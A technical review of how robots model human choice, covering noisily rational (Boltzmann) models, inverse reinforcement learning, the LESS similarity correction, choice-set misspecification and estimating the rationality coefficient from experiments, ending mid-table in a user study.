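# Models of Human Rationality in Human-Robot Interaction: How Well They Predict People and How They Hold Up When the Context Changes

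## What an explicit model of a person is and how a robot uses it

Human-robot interaction is the study of robots that work with or near people, such as arms on a shared workbench or self-driving cars in ordinary traffic. Such a robot has to anticipate what the people around it will do. One way to do this is with an explicit model of a person, which specifies what the person wants and how their wants and beliefs lead to actions. Most explicit models start from rational choice. In the textbook chapter *Rationality*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) call a choice rational when the person expects it to yield the highest utility among the available options. Utility means how much something is worth to that person, in money or otherwise. The person doesn't have to know everything or be right. People fall short of even this standard, and explicit models differ mostly in how they account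 for that.

Suppose a robot arm and a person are assembling a lamp at one table, with sockets in a tray on the left and switches in a tray on the right. If the robot has the assembly plan, which shows that the person needs a socket next, it can predict a reach to the left and keep its gripper out of that half of the table. If the robot has no plan but its camera detects a hand moving left, it can infer that the person probably wants a socket and fetch the ring that holds the socket in place. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, use "forward model" for a model that predicts actions from known wants and "inverse model" for one that infers wants from actions. The inverse model includes the forward model, because to interpret a leftward reach, the robot needs to know how likely that reach would be if the person wanted a socket and how likely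 it would be if the person wanted a switch. An error in the forward model therefore makes both the robot's predictions and its inferences less accurate.

### The parts of the model, and the alternative to it

A reward function is a formula that scores outcomes or actions by how much the person values them. Engineers often write it as a weighted sum of measurable features, where each weight reflects how much that feature matters to the person. The features for a simulated driver in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) were closeness to the other car, closeness to the lane edges, forward progress, the harshness of steering and acceleration, and whether the car was leaving the road.

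A policy gives the probability of each action a person might take in each situation. It describes behaviour without explaining it. The planner maps a person's reward function to their policy, and it contains every assumption about how rational the person is, including how far ahead they look and how often they make mistakes.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given an assumed planner. A person who reaches to the left could want a socket and be choosing well, but the reach fits equally well if they want a switch and reliably pick the wrong tray. Only the assumed planner rules out the second reading.

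Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the behaviour. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes a handover task in which participants took an object from a robot and put it down at a goal location. People can be short-sighted in such a task, taking a mug with whatever grip is comfortable at that moment even though they will have to change it to set the mug on the shelf. A robot that assumes people plan ahead to the shelf would most likely infer that the person doesn't mind an awkward finish, when in fact the person does mind but didn't think that far ahead.

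The alternative is a learned predictor (or black-box model), usually a neural network, fitted to behaviour with no stated goals or decision rule. In the driving study by Swamy and colleagues, the network predicted the human driver's plan from the robot's plan and both cars' recent movements and current state, so nobody had to guess what drivers want. The characteristic danger is covariate shift, in which the predictor is used in situations that were rare or absent in its training data. A robot can cause this shift itself when it acts on the predictions and creates situations that the training data never covered. Small errors then compound, and a predictor with error rate ε on test data can accumulate errors of order εT² over T steps.

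### The noisily rational formula

The commonest planner in this field is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, model. It assumes that people choose options with probability proportional to the exponential of their scaled reward:

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(a′))

Here R(a) is the reward of option a, and the sum runs over all the options a′. The scale β is the rationality coefficient. Suppose a person chooses between two routes across a room, with rewards 1 and 0. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, so the probability of taking the better route is 0.50. It rises to 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3, and approaches 1 as β grows without limit.

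In this formula, only differences in reward matter, because adding the same amount to every option cancels out. β always appears multiplied by R, so a robot cannot tell from choices alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. For example, rewards of 3 and 0 at β = 1 give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 1 and 0 at β = 3. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale of either β or R by some other means, or by convention.

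The robot runs the model backwards to infer what the person wants from what they do. It starts with a probability for each thing the person might want, multiplies it by the probability of the observed action under that want, and rescales the results to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, and Dragan applies the same update to whole trajectories instead of single actions. The value of β affects how quickly the robot becomes confident about what the person wants, as well as how well it predicts their actions. At the lamp table, suppose a reach toward the wanted tray has reward 1, a reach toward the other tray has reward 0, and the robot starts with equal probabilities for the two wants. A robot that assumes β = 1 gives "wants a socket" a probability of 0.73 after one reach to the left and 0.88 after two independent reaches. A robot that assumes β = 3 gives it 0.95 after one reach and more than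 0.99 after two. If the person's real β is 1, the second robot assigns 95% probability to its conclusion after a single reach, but that conclusion is wrong 27% of the time.

The formula doesn't specify what counts as an option. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of three equally good paths from A to B, two of which begin with the same stretch. If the options are whole paths, each path has a probability of one third. If the traveller applies the formula separately at each junction, the path that starts on its own has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each, and these probabilities are different for the return trip. Both versions are called "noisily rational", but they are different claims about how people choose.

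Researchers still routinely use the Boltzmann rule. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) applies it to a person walking toward an unknown goal, with finite sets of candidate goals and candidate values of β. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a mixture in which the person acts out of habit with some probability and otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule.

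### Where the pieces came from

Doubts about perfect rationality predate the robotics research. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that economic theory assumed people had nearly complete knowledge, stable preferences and unlimited skill at calculation. Simon saw no evidence that anyone performed the required computations in choices of any complexity, and wanted an account of rationality compatible with the information and computing power that organisms actually have. Under this view, called bounded rationality, people decide as well as limited time, memory, foresight and information allow. In one example, a person selling a house treats $15,000 as acceptable and may have to take or refuse each offer before the next one arrives. In another, sixteen moves from a middle-game chess position allow about 10²⁴ variations, but Simon cut the lines worth examining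 to fewer than 100 by looking only for clearly won positions.

The noisily rational formula is not a formal version of this idea. It treats every limitation as noise around the best option, with serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, whereas Simon's house seller follows a definite rule and could apply it without random error. When people err in a consistent direction, lowering β makes the model's predictions less confident but does not correct them.

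The formula's form comes from mathematical psychology. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed the choice axiom, under which the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. The Boltzmann rule satisfies it, since the odds of a over b are exp(β(R(a) − R(b))), which depend only on those two options. According to Decision Science News, Luce offered the axiom as a deliberately simple theory with testable consequences, not as the correct theory of choice. It leaves out the similarity between options, which causes problems when two of them are near-duplicates. The axiom is also hard to test thoroughly. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that Luce's original characterisation needs choices from every possible menu, which most experiments and surveys can't collect.

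In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in a survey of later work, define it more loosely as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour. The first definition assumes optimal behaviour, but real demonstrations are rarely optimal. Even when they are, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

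Ziebart and colleagues dealt with both difficulties by using the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the average features of the observed behaviour, such as the miles of motorway or the number of left turns. Their method picks the one that adds no further preference among paths. When actions have deterministic outcomes, this distribution makes a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The Boltzmann form thus entered robotics through a statistical argument for assuming no more than the data support, which is a good reason to use it as a default but not evidence that people choose this way.

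Psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) used the same mathematics in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposing that people infer each other's goals by inverting a model of a noisily rational planner. Sixteen participants watched animated dots move through small mazes and rated which of three marked goals each dot was heading for. When a dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, participants rated the goal straight through the gap as less likely, as the model predicts. The best-fitting version of the model allowed the dot's goal to change along the way, whereas a simpler version with one fixed goal could explain a detour only as noise. Because the experimenters drew the dots' paths, the result is evidence about how observers interpret action, but it does not show whether people act like noisily rational planners.

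### What can change between fitting and use

A context change is a difference between the setting where a model was fitted and the one where a robot uses it. Explicit models are attractive because what a person wants might stay the same across such a change even when their behaviour doesn't. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) used a rational-agent model to predict how an agent would act in new situations or under altered constraints. Ho and Griffiths say that engineers need models that are both accurate and generalisable, and observe that theories of human decision-making have tended to gain one property at the expense of the other.

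Changes in the task come in several kinds, and each leans on a different part of the model.

- **New options.** A third tray appears on the table. The model can score it if the reward function uses features that the new tray shares with the old ones, and the prediction then rests on Luce's assumption about odds.
- **New stakes.** The parts become fragile or expensive. If all rewards triple and β stays put, the formula predicts that a person who chose the better option 73% of the time will now choose it 95% of the time. That is a substantial claim about human carefulness, and an experiment can check it.
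- **New dynamics.** The arm moves faster, or the person's tool is heavier. The wants may be the same, but the planner has to reflect what the person believes about the new machinery, which may lag behind the facts.

The social setting can also change when a person gets a new partner or role. For example, they might share a table with a robot instead of a colleague, or give orders instead of taking turns. The reward function itself may then change, since people can care how a partner fares but may not care in the same way about a machine.

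People also change while the setting stays the same. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* allows for preferences and rationality that drift over time. *AToM* (2025) predicts human motion over long interactions with a robot, and it criticises earlier methods because they sort people into types without explaining why people change their behaviour from one encounter to the next.

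### Yardsticks, and why they disagree

The simplest measure of a model is accuracy, which is how often the person takes the option the model ranks as most likely. A finer measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares whole distributions. If people choose option a with frequency p(a) and the model gives it probability q(a), the divergence is Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)). It is zero for a perfect match and becomes large when the model gives a probability near zero to something people do.

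Take the two routes again, and suppose people really behave as β = 1 implies. Three models, which differ only in the β they assume, score as follows (natural logarithms):

| Assumed β | Predicted chance of better route | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 73% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 73% | 0.27 |

The overconfident model ties for first place on accuracy but scores worse than a coin toss on KL divergence. KL divergence is the measure to use when a robot has to decide whether it can safely swing its arm through space where a person might step.

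On the taxi data that Ziebart and colleagues used, the measures happened to agree. The data covered over 100,000 miles of real driving by 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, with no robot involved, and included 7,403 test trips. Given the start and end of a trip, the maximum-entropy model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest-route model. The maximum-entropy model also gave the drivers' actual paths a higher average log probability than the junction-by-junction version of the formula. The fastest-route model has no score on this measure because it predicts a single route without assigning probabilities.

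Regret is the reward lost by acting on an inferred reward function instead of the true one. Suppose a robot infers that the two routes are worth 3 and 0 to a person, when the true values are 1 and 0. With β fixed at 1, its predictions are those in the bottom row of the table, the worst of the three by KL divergence. But a robot choosing a route for the person would still pick the right one, so its regret would be zero. A much smaller error that reversed the order of two routes would lead the robot to pick the worse one and lose reward every time.

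Team performance, such as the time a person and a robot need to finish a job together, is the least direct measure of the model but the closest to what users care about. Dragan reports an online experiment in which 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a robot avatar. Two of the robots modeled the person as a perfect collaborator. One computed the best joint plan at the outset and stuck to its own share of it, while the other computed a new plan after every target the person reached. Teams with the replanning robot finished significantly faster. The model was equally wrong in both cases, but frequent replanning made up for much of the effect of its errors. Good team performance therefore doesn't show that the model is accurate, and Swamy and colleagues found that better predictions don't necessarily lead to better plans. *AToM* notes that few studies have compared how different prediction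 methods affect the robot's planning.

### What simulated people can't show

Much of the evidence in this field comes from simulated people, programs that stand in for a human. Researchers use them partly because trials in which robots fail around real people are expensive and, on a road, dangerous. Simulation also makes regret easy to compute, because the programmer wrote the true reward function, and it lets researchers introduce one flaw at a time and measure how much it worsens performance.

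A test on a simulated driver cannot show that a model fits people, because it uses no data from people. In the first experiment by Swamy and colleagues, the simulated driver used exactly the features and planning method that the explicit model assumed. Success there shows that the algorithm can recover a rule that someone programmed. Later experiments altered the driver in ways meant to resemble human failings. One version drove slowly and stopped whenever another car came within two car lengths behind, to imitate a nervous beginner. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that their results rest on hypothetical human behaviour.

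Experiments with real participants have the opposite problem, since researchers cannot directly observe what a person wants. Some researchers therefore assign the rewards. Ho and Griffiths describe a grid task in which participants earned 10 points for reaching a goal and lost 2 for stepping on certain tiles, so that the experimenters could compare the rewards an algorithm inferred with the ones they had set. The assigned rewards match what participants wanted only if they cared about the points in the proportions the experimenters intended.

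## How people choose among options, and what happens when the options change

Suppose the person at the lamp table likes the left and right trays equally. The noisily rational rule gives a reach to each side a probability of 0.50. If the robot's list of options instead contains three slightly different reaches to the right, the rule gives each of the four reaches 0.25. The probability of a reach to the left drops by half, although neither the person nor the trays have changed. This duplicates problem follows from Luce's axiom, which keeps the odds between the left reach and the original right reach at one to one. Each near-copy therefore takes probability from every existing option in the same proportion, even from options it barely resembles. A person would more plausibly decide between left and right first and hardly care which of the three right-hand reaches they made.

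Robots constantly run into this problem because they predict people's paths, and between any two paths there is a third. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) point out that paths also cluster unevenly. A path that squeezes between two obstacles has few neighbours, while a path through open space has many. The standard rule therefore overestimates how often people go through the open space, regardless of their preferences.

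The same flaw distorts what the robot infers. In the earlier lamp-table calculation with β = 1, a single reach to either side gave a probability of 0.73 that the person wanted the tray on that side. If the robot's list has one reach to the left and three to the right, that probability is 0.81 after a reach to the left but only 0.63 after a reach to the right. Bobu and colleagues describe this as over-learning from paths with few neighbours and under-learning from paths with many.

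Transport researchers met the problem earlier, because different routes often share stretches of road. *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) traces their corrections for overlap back to 1996, and *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) uses one of them, the path-size term. The problem also affects language models trained on people's choices between answers. In an example from *RLHF and IIA* (2023), the options are the one-word messages "dog", "cat" and "feline", and adding "feline" shouldn't make anyone less likely to choose "dog". *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that near-duplicate answers can distort the reward the standard method learns, and proposes weighting each answer by its similarity to the others.

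### The LESS rule

Bobu and colleagues made a similar correction for robots, which they named LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". They started from an economic model in which a person first chooses an attribute, such as "green", and then an option that has it. LESS replaces attributes with the measurable features of a path and allows for degrees of similarity:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′

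Here ξ is a path, R(ξ) is its reward (with β folded in), and s(ξ, ξ′) is the similarity between the features of two paths. The integral adds up similarity over all paths, so it is large for a path with many others like it, and dividing by it makes similar paths share probability. In an example with four equally good paths, one on the left and three on the right, Bobu and colleagues give the left path a probability of 1/2 and each right-hand path 1/6.

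The similarity between two paths falls with the distance d between their features, in proportion to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the bandwidth. If σ is tiny, each path is similar only to itself, so all the denominators are equal and LESS reduces to the standard rule. The same happens if σ is huge, because every path is then equally similar to every other. The correction works only at intermediate values of σ, where the three right-hand paths count as similar to each other but not to the left one.

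Bobu and colleagues set the bandwidth σ automatically by fitting a density to a sample of the available paths. The bandwidth therefore depends on the geometry of the paths, not on data about which paths people regard as similar. As printed, their criterion includes each path's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as σ shrinks, so an implementation has to drop that term or set a minimum value for σ.

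### The LESS experiment

Bobu and colleagues tested people in a web browser, without a robot. They recruited 80 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 3 who failed an attention check. Participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. In the control trial, one group saw a path around the left of the obstacle, its mirror image around the right, and a poor path straight through the obstacle, which served as the attention check. In the experimental trial, a separate group saw the same three paths plus two more on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original right-hand path.

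The control trial got around the fact that nobody knows how much people like each path. Left took 47.5% of the control choices, which fixes the relative weights of left and right at 0.475 and 0.525. Bobu and colleagues assumed that each added path was worth as much as the original right-hand one. The standard rule then predicts a left share of

0.475 / (0.475 + 3 × 0.525) = 0.23

For LESS, the left path was assigned a density of 1 and each of the three right-hand paths a density of 3. Because LESS divides each path's weight by its density, the predicted share for the left path stays at 47.5%. Participants chose the left path 41% of the time.

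That is much closer to LESS, but the experimental trial had only 37 participants, so 41% means 15 people. Their choices differed significantly from the standard prediction (p < 0.05) and not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). However, this test treats the control share as exact, although it was estimated from only 40 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups raises the p-value against the standard prediction to about 0.08. The lack of a significant difference from LESS also does not show that LESS was right. In an equivalence test, Bobu and colleagues could rule out only errors larger than about 16 percentage points in the left share that LESS predicted.

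Using densities of 1 and 3 also treats the right-hand paths as identical. If people saw them as only partly alike, LESS could predict any left share between 23% and 47.5%, and a density of 2.3 would reproduce the 41% exactly. The experiment therefore supports the idea that similar paths share probability, but it doesn't test the method for choosing σ.

Both models predicted an even split among the three right-hand paths, but people somewhat preferred the one that spent the most time in the rightmost column of the grid. Bobu and colleagues suspect that the reward function was missing a feature, such as distance from the obstacle, and correcting for similarity can't make up for such an omission.

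Bobu and colleagues used simulated people to test whether LESS also improves inference. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each rule and inferred the rewards with both rules. For both kinds of demonstrations, inference was better when the robot assumed the rule that had produced them. The case for using LESS with real people therefore depends on the browser experiment.

Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a physical robot arm with seven joints by hand as it carried a coffee mug. The tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, or away from the person's body. A robot can't score every possible path for such an arm, so it scores a sample, and a different sample can lead to a different conclusion. The researchers drew ten samples at each of five sizes, from 10 to 1,000 paths, and measured how much the conclusions varied.

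On the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions from a single demonstration than the other rule did with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths. With 300 or more, the two rules were equally consistent. The table task showed a similar trend, but on the third task the rules differed only at 1,000 paths. When the robot pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the other rule was more consistent. These results don't show whether the conclusions were accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

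### Later tests with people

Few further studies have tested similarity-aware models with people in settings relevant to robots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists LESS among the alternatives to the Boltzmann rule and cites Bobu and colleagues' own experiments as evidence for it.

The closest later test, Al-Haideri and Farooq's *From GEV to ResLogit* (2026), used recordings of real pedestrians near autonomous vehicles. It treated each second of walking as a choice among nine moves, which combined slowing down, keeping pace or speeding up with veering left, going straight or veering right. On 1,850 decisions, it compared the standard rule with four versions that let neighbouring moves share probability. The average log probability of the pedestrians' actual moves rose from −2.147 under the standard rule to −2.137 under the best of the four. Guessing evenly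 among the nine moves would score −2.197, so all five models were barely better than chance.

A hybrid that added a small neural network to the standard rule scored −1.716, and Al-Haideri and Farooq credit the network with learning how neighbouring moves substitute for one another. But the hybrid also used the distance and direction to the pedestrian's destination, which the other models lacked. Of its eight reward weights, only the two for distance and direction differed significantly from zero. The "destination" was the pedestrian's last recorded position, which wouldn't be available to a car on the road in advance. The comparison can't separate the effect of the network from that of this extra information. It is also a weak test of the duplicates problem, which arises when the options change, because pedestrians had the same nine moves every time.

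Luce's assumption has been tested more directly, though not with robots. In *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) asked people online which of several foods most resembled a target food, and varied the foods on offer. In one question, adding a strawberry increased kiwi's share, while adding a pear increased raspberry's, apparently because the added fruit took more from the fruit of its own colour. The odds between two options depended on which others were on offer, both in questions designed to show this, which 207 people answered, and in questions with randomly chosen foods. The effect was modest in both surveys, with shifts about 14% as large as the ordinary spread in how similar the foods seemed. Luce's assumption may therefore be false but approximately right for everyday sets of options, at least in judgements about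 food.

Neither rule can reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is similar to an existing one but clearly worse makes people choose the existing one more often. In *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) produced the effect with star shapes on a screen but found no overall effect with rectangles in the same layout. They also cite a study with films that found no effect at all.

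LESS predicts the reverse of the attraction effect because its denominator counts similar options regardless of their quality. For example, a person might choose between two equally good paths, left and right, and a bad third path whose reward is 3 lower and whose similarity to the right path is half that of an exact copy. The standard rule gives left and right a probability of 0.49 each, while LESS gives left 0.59 and right 0.39. A robot using LESS should therefore probably leave paths with very low rewards out of its list.

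### Options the person never considered

Both rules need a choice set, which is a list of what the person could have done. Researchers rarely know it. In a real road network, for example, nobody can list all the feasible routes, and the data don't show which ones a traveller considered (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019, *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*).

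Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about the choice set, the options a person chose among. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and the shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

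Freedman and colleagues simulated all the people in their experiments. Each simulated person took the best available path across a small grid containing lava, and the robot inferred the person's rewards from that path while assuming a different set of options. Regret was measured against a robot that knew the person's real options, rather than against the true reward function, so it could be negative if the wrong assumption happened to lead to a better result. For scale, reaching the goal was worth 2.

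| Robot's assumed options, compared with the person's | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

Errors did almost no harm on average when the person could choose the best option in either set. Freedman and colleagues also proved that expected regret is zero if the person would pick the same option from both sets and the robot is as likely to have the larger set as the smaller one. Real robots are unlikely to meet the second condition, since their designers tend to assume people can do anything the machine can.

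The severe errors arose when the best option wasn't available to the person and the robot's list also left out some of the options the person did have. Suppose someone can choose only between two long paths through lava and takes the slightly better one. If the robot's list leaves out the worse path, and every other path on it is shorter and has less lava, the robot infers that the person likes long walks through lava, because they chose the worst path on the list. Such reversals were rare. The median regret was zero for every type of error, and a single trial with a regret of 24.7 accounts for about half of the 2.059 average.

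Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic mistake, again with a simulated person. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's list included one more path, which avoided the lava altogether but never reached the goal. The extra path led to a regret of 0.666.

Researchers disagree about whether robots should err toward assuming that a person had many options or few. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming few. In their example, a person steering a robot arm with a joystick wants to keep a cup of coffee upright but can't avoid spilling most of the coffee. A robot that assumes the person could have made any movement concludes that they wanted to spill it. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that, if the person is perfectly rational, a robot that assumes too few options may learn nothing but never rules out the true reward,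 whereas one that assumes too many can become certain of a false reward.

Whether the best option was available to the person explains the disagreement. If it was, a large set is harmless (second row of the table). If it wasn't, a large set produces a regret of 0.228 (fourth row), compared with 0.04 for a set containing only options the person could carry out (first row). People operating a robot arm with a joystick often can't perform the movement they want, so the smaller set looks safer for them.

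People who are trying to teach a robot avoid showing it bad options, so the robot can't learn all of their options just by watching. With only two possible movements and β = 5, Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that the worse one has at most a 29% chance of appearing at all in 50 demonstrations. They instead had the robot generate alternatives that the person could almost certainly have produced, such as noisier versions of the demonstration or versions with fewer joystick commands.

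They tested this with ten students and a physical robot arm. The students gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks, all with a built-in handicap. In the coffee task, for example, moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. The robot that assumed a small set of similar and simpler alternatives estimated the intended rewards more accurately, and with lower regret, than one that assumed people could demonstrate anything. The students also rated it higher. But the experimenters chose handicaps that made the ideal movement impossible in every task, which is the situation that favours small choice sets. The study therefore doesn't show how much assuming a small set hurts performance when people can move as they want.

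## How noisy people are, and whether one estimate carries over

A robot with the right list of options must still estimate how often people will miss the best one. In the noisily rational model, β sets that rate, and researchers often choose its value without measuring it. For example, the robot in *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) infers a user's goal while helping them reach it. Its user model includes the parameter β, and the paper mentions learning parameter values from demonstrations only as an alternative.

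### What β absorbs

A fitted β reflects everything that makes people depart from the choices the reward function favours. Slips of the hand and lapses of attention lower β, but so does a joystick that overshoots, even when the person has chosen correctly. β also falls when the reward function leaves out something people care about. For example, a robot whose reward function ignores the distance to an obstacle has to treat a preference for keeping clear of it as noise.

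This causes trouble when the context changes. Suppose a person whose β is always 3 crosses a room by one of two routes, worth 1 and 0, and so takes the better route 95% of the time. On one crossing in five, a colleague stands in that route and lowers its reward to −1, but the robot's reward function doesn't include colleagues. Over many crossings, the robot sees the person take that route 77% of the time and fits β = 1.2. When the colleague goes on holiday, the person goes back to taking it 95% of the time, but the robot still predicts 77%.

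Inconsistent answers don't always mean a low β. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that people who saw the same scenarios repeatedly gave less stable answers to the difficult ones. The noisily rational formula predicts this with a constant β if the options in difficult scenarios are worth nearly the same.

### Separating β from the size of the reward

Researchers can infer only the product of β and the reward from people's choices, so many leave β out of the formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that this amounts to setting β to 1. This is harmless for predicting more choices of the same kind, but it causes problems when the robot combines two kinds of evidence, such as demonstrations and answers to questions, because the robot then gives careless responses as much weight as careful ones.

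Researchers can separate β from the reward by using a calibration task whose rewards they know. If they tell a participant that two routes earn 2 points and 0 points, and the participant takes the better one 73% of the time, β times the 2-point difference must be 1, so β is 0.5 per point. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes a procedure that first estimates the product of β and the reward, then uses known payments to recover β. If a person picks A over B 73% of the time, and 88% of the time once A pays an extra euro, the extra euro has raised the log odds from 1 to 2. β is therefore 1 per euro, and A was already worth one euro more than B to this person.

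β therefore has a unit. A value of 0.5 per point says nothing about how carefully someone avoids spilling coffee until the researcher decides how many points a spill is worth.

### Fitting β with known rewards

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether measuring β works better than assuming it. The task was to cross a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, each with a different reward. The robot had to infer those rewards from three kinds of feedback. In a demonstration, the person steers across the grid, choosing one action at each step. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two complete paths. In an emergency stop, the person watches the robot follow a path and chooses when to halt it, so the options are all possible stopping times.

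To calibrate β, the robot gave the person four known reward functions, collected five responses to each, and chose the β that made those 20 responses most probable. It then collected five responses to an unknown reward function and used the fitted β to infer the rewards. Ghosal and colleagues scored the result by normalised regret, which is 0 if the robot does as well as it would with the true rewards and 1 if it does no better than moving at random.

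When simulated people followed the noisily rational rule, the fitted β differed from the true value by only about 0.05 on average. A robot using the fitted β had regret close to that of a robot that knew the true β. A robot that assumed β = 1 did much worse when people were noisier than that, but about as well when they were less noisy.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes exactly. Some were short-sighted, some cared mostly about the best moment of a path, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about where their actions would lead. For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret with the first two biases but not with the third. When a simulated person had both of the first two biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. These results are more favorable to the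 noisily rational model than those Chan, Critch and Dragan reported in 2021 with similar simulated biases.

The β fitted to the optimistic people varied considerably from one reward function to another, although the grid and the controls stayed the same. This was an early sign that an estimate made for one task may not carry over to another.

### Why it is safer to guess low

Suppose the assembly plan at the lamp table gives a 0.9 probability that the person needs a socket from the left tray. They do need one, but absent-mindedly reach right. Reaching toward the tray that holds the needed part is worth 1, and reaching toward the other is worth 0.

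| β the robot assumes | Chance of such a slip, according to the model | Probability of "wants a socket" after the slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.06 |

At β = 1, the robot treats the reach as a plausible slip and still prepares for a socket. At β = 5, it assumes slips are so rare that this one reach makes it abandon the plan. Ghosal and colleagues prove the general rule that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

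Guessing low also has a drawback, because the robot then needs more evidence to correct a mistake. If the plan is wrong and the person wants a switch, the robot that assumes β = 5 corrects itself after one reach to the right, while the robot that assumes β = 1 needs three.

Ghosal and colleagues go further, offering a proof that if a person always chooses perfectly, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. This isn't true in general. If two routes are worth 1 and 0.9 and the person takes the first, rewards of 1 and 0 fit that choice better than the true ones at any finite β above zero, because the larger gap makes the choice more probable. The false rewards still rank the routes correctly, so a robot choosing between the two would pick the better one. Similarly, in the simulations, assuming too low a β made the inferred reward values less accurate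 but barely raised regret.

An appendix to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* varies the default β, using demonstrations from simulated short-sighted people. Lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 brought the robot using it closer to the one with a fitted β, and raising it to 5 made that robot perform worse.

### When comparisons inform more than demonstrations

The advice to guess β low applies when a robot is interpreting feedback. A robot that also chooses which kind of feedback to request needs to know how noisy each kind is, and a low guess can mislead it. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed a β of 1 for all three treated comparisons as less reliable than they were and demonstrations as more reliable, so it requested the wrong kinds of feedback.

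Ghosal and colleagues also found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations even when β is the same for every kind of feedback. Many possible paths reveal little about a person's preferences, and a noisy person giving a demonstration often ends up with one of them. A comparison can exclude those paths, which can outweigh the advantage of letting the person choose from every possible path.

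Suppose the person at the lamp table has β = 1. A definite reach into a tray scores 1 if the tray holds the part they want and −1 if it doesn't. They could also make any of eight vague movements, four toward each tray, which score 0.2 toward the correct tray and −0.2 toward the other. If they can make any of these ten movements, they head toward the correct tray 68% of the time. If the robot offers only the two definite reaches, they choose the correct tray 88% of the time.

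The robot has to offer a relevant pair of options. Asking someone to choose between sockets and switches reveals little if they want a cable, and the risk of asking a useless question grows with the number of things they might want. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative when β was high, and comparisons were more informative when it was low. This weakens the case for the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons, at least for noisy people.

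### The test with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study with seven people aged 21 to 58, who used the same grid on a computer, without a physical robot. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which were shown on the screen. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult because the grid advanced six steps per second and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour.

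The researchers held out each of the five reward functions in turn, fitted β to the person's responses for the other four, and tested the inference on the one held out. This gave 35 trials.

| Feedback | Fitted β against β = 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Fitted better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Robot chooses between the two | Fitted better | 0.0001 |

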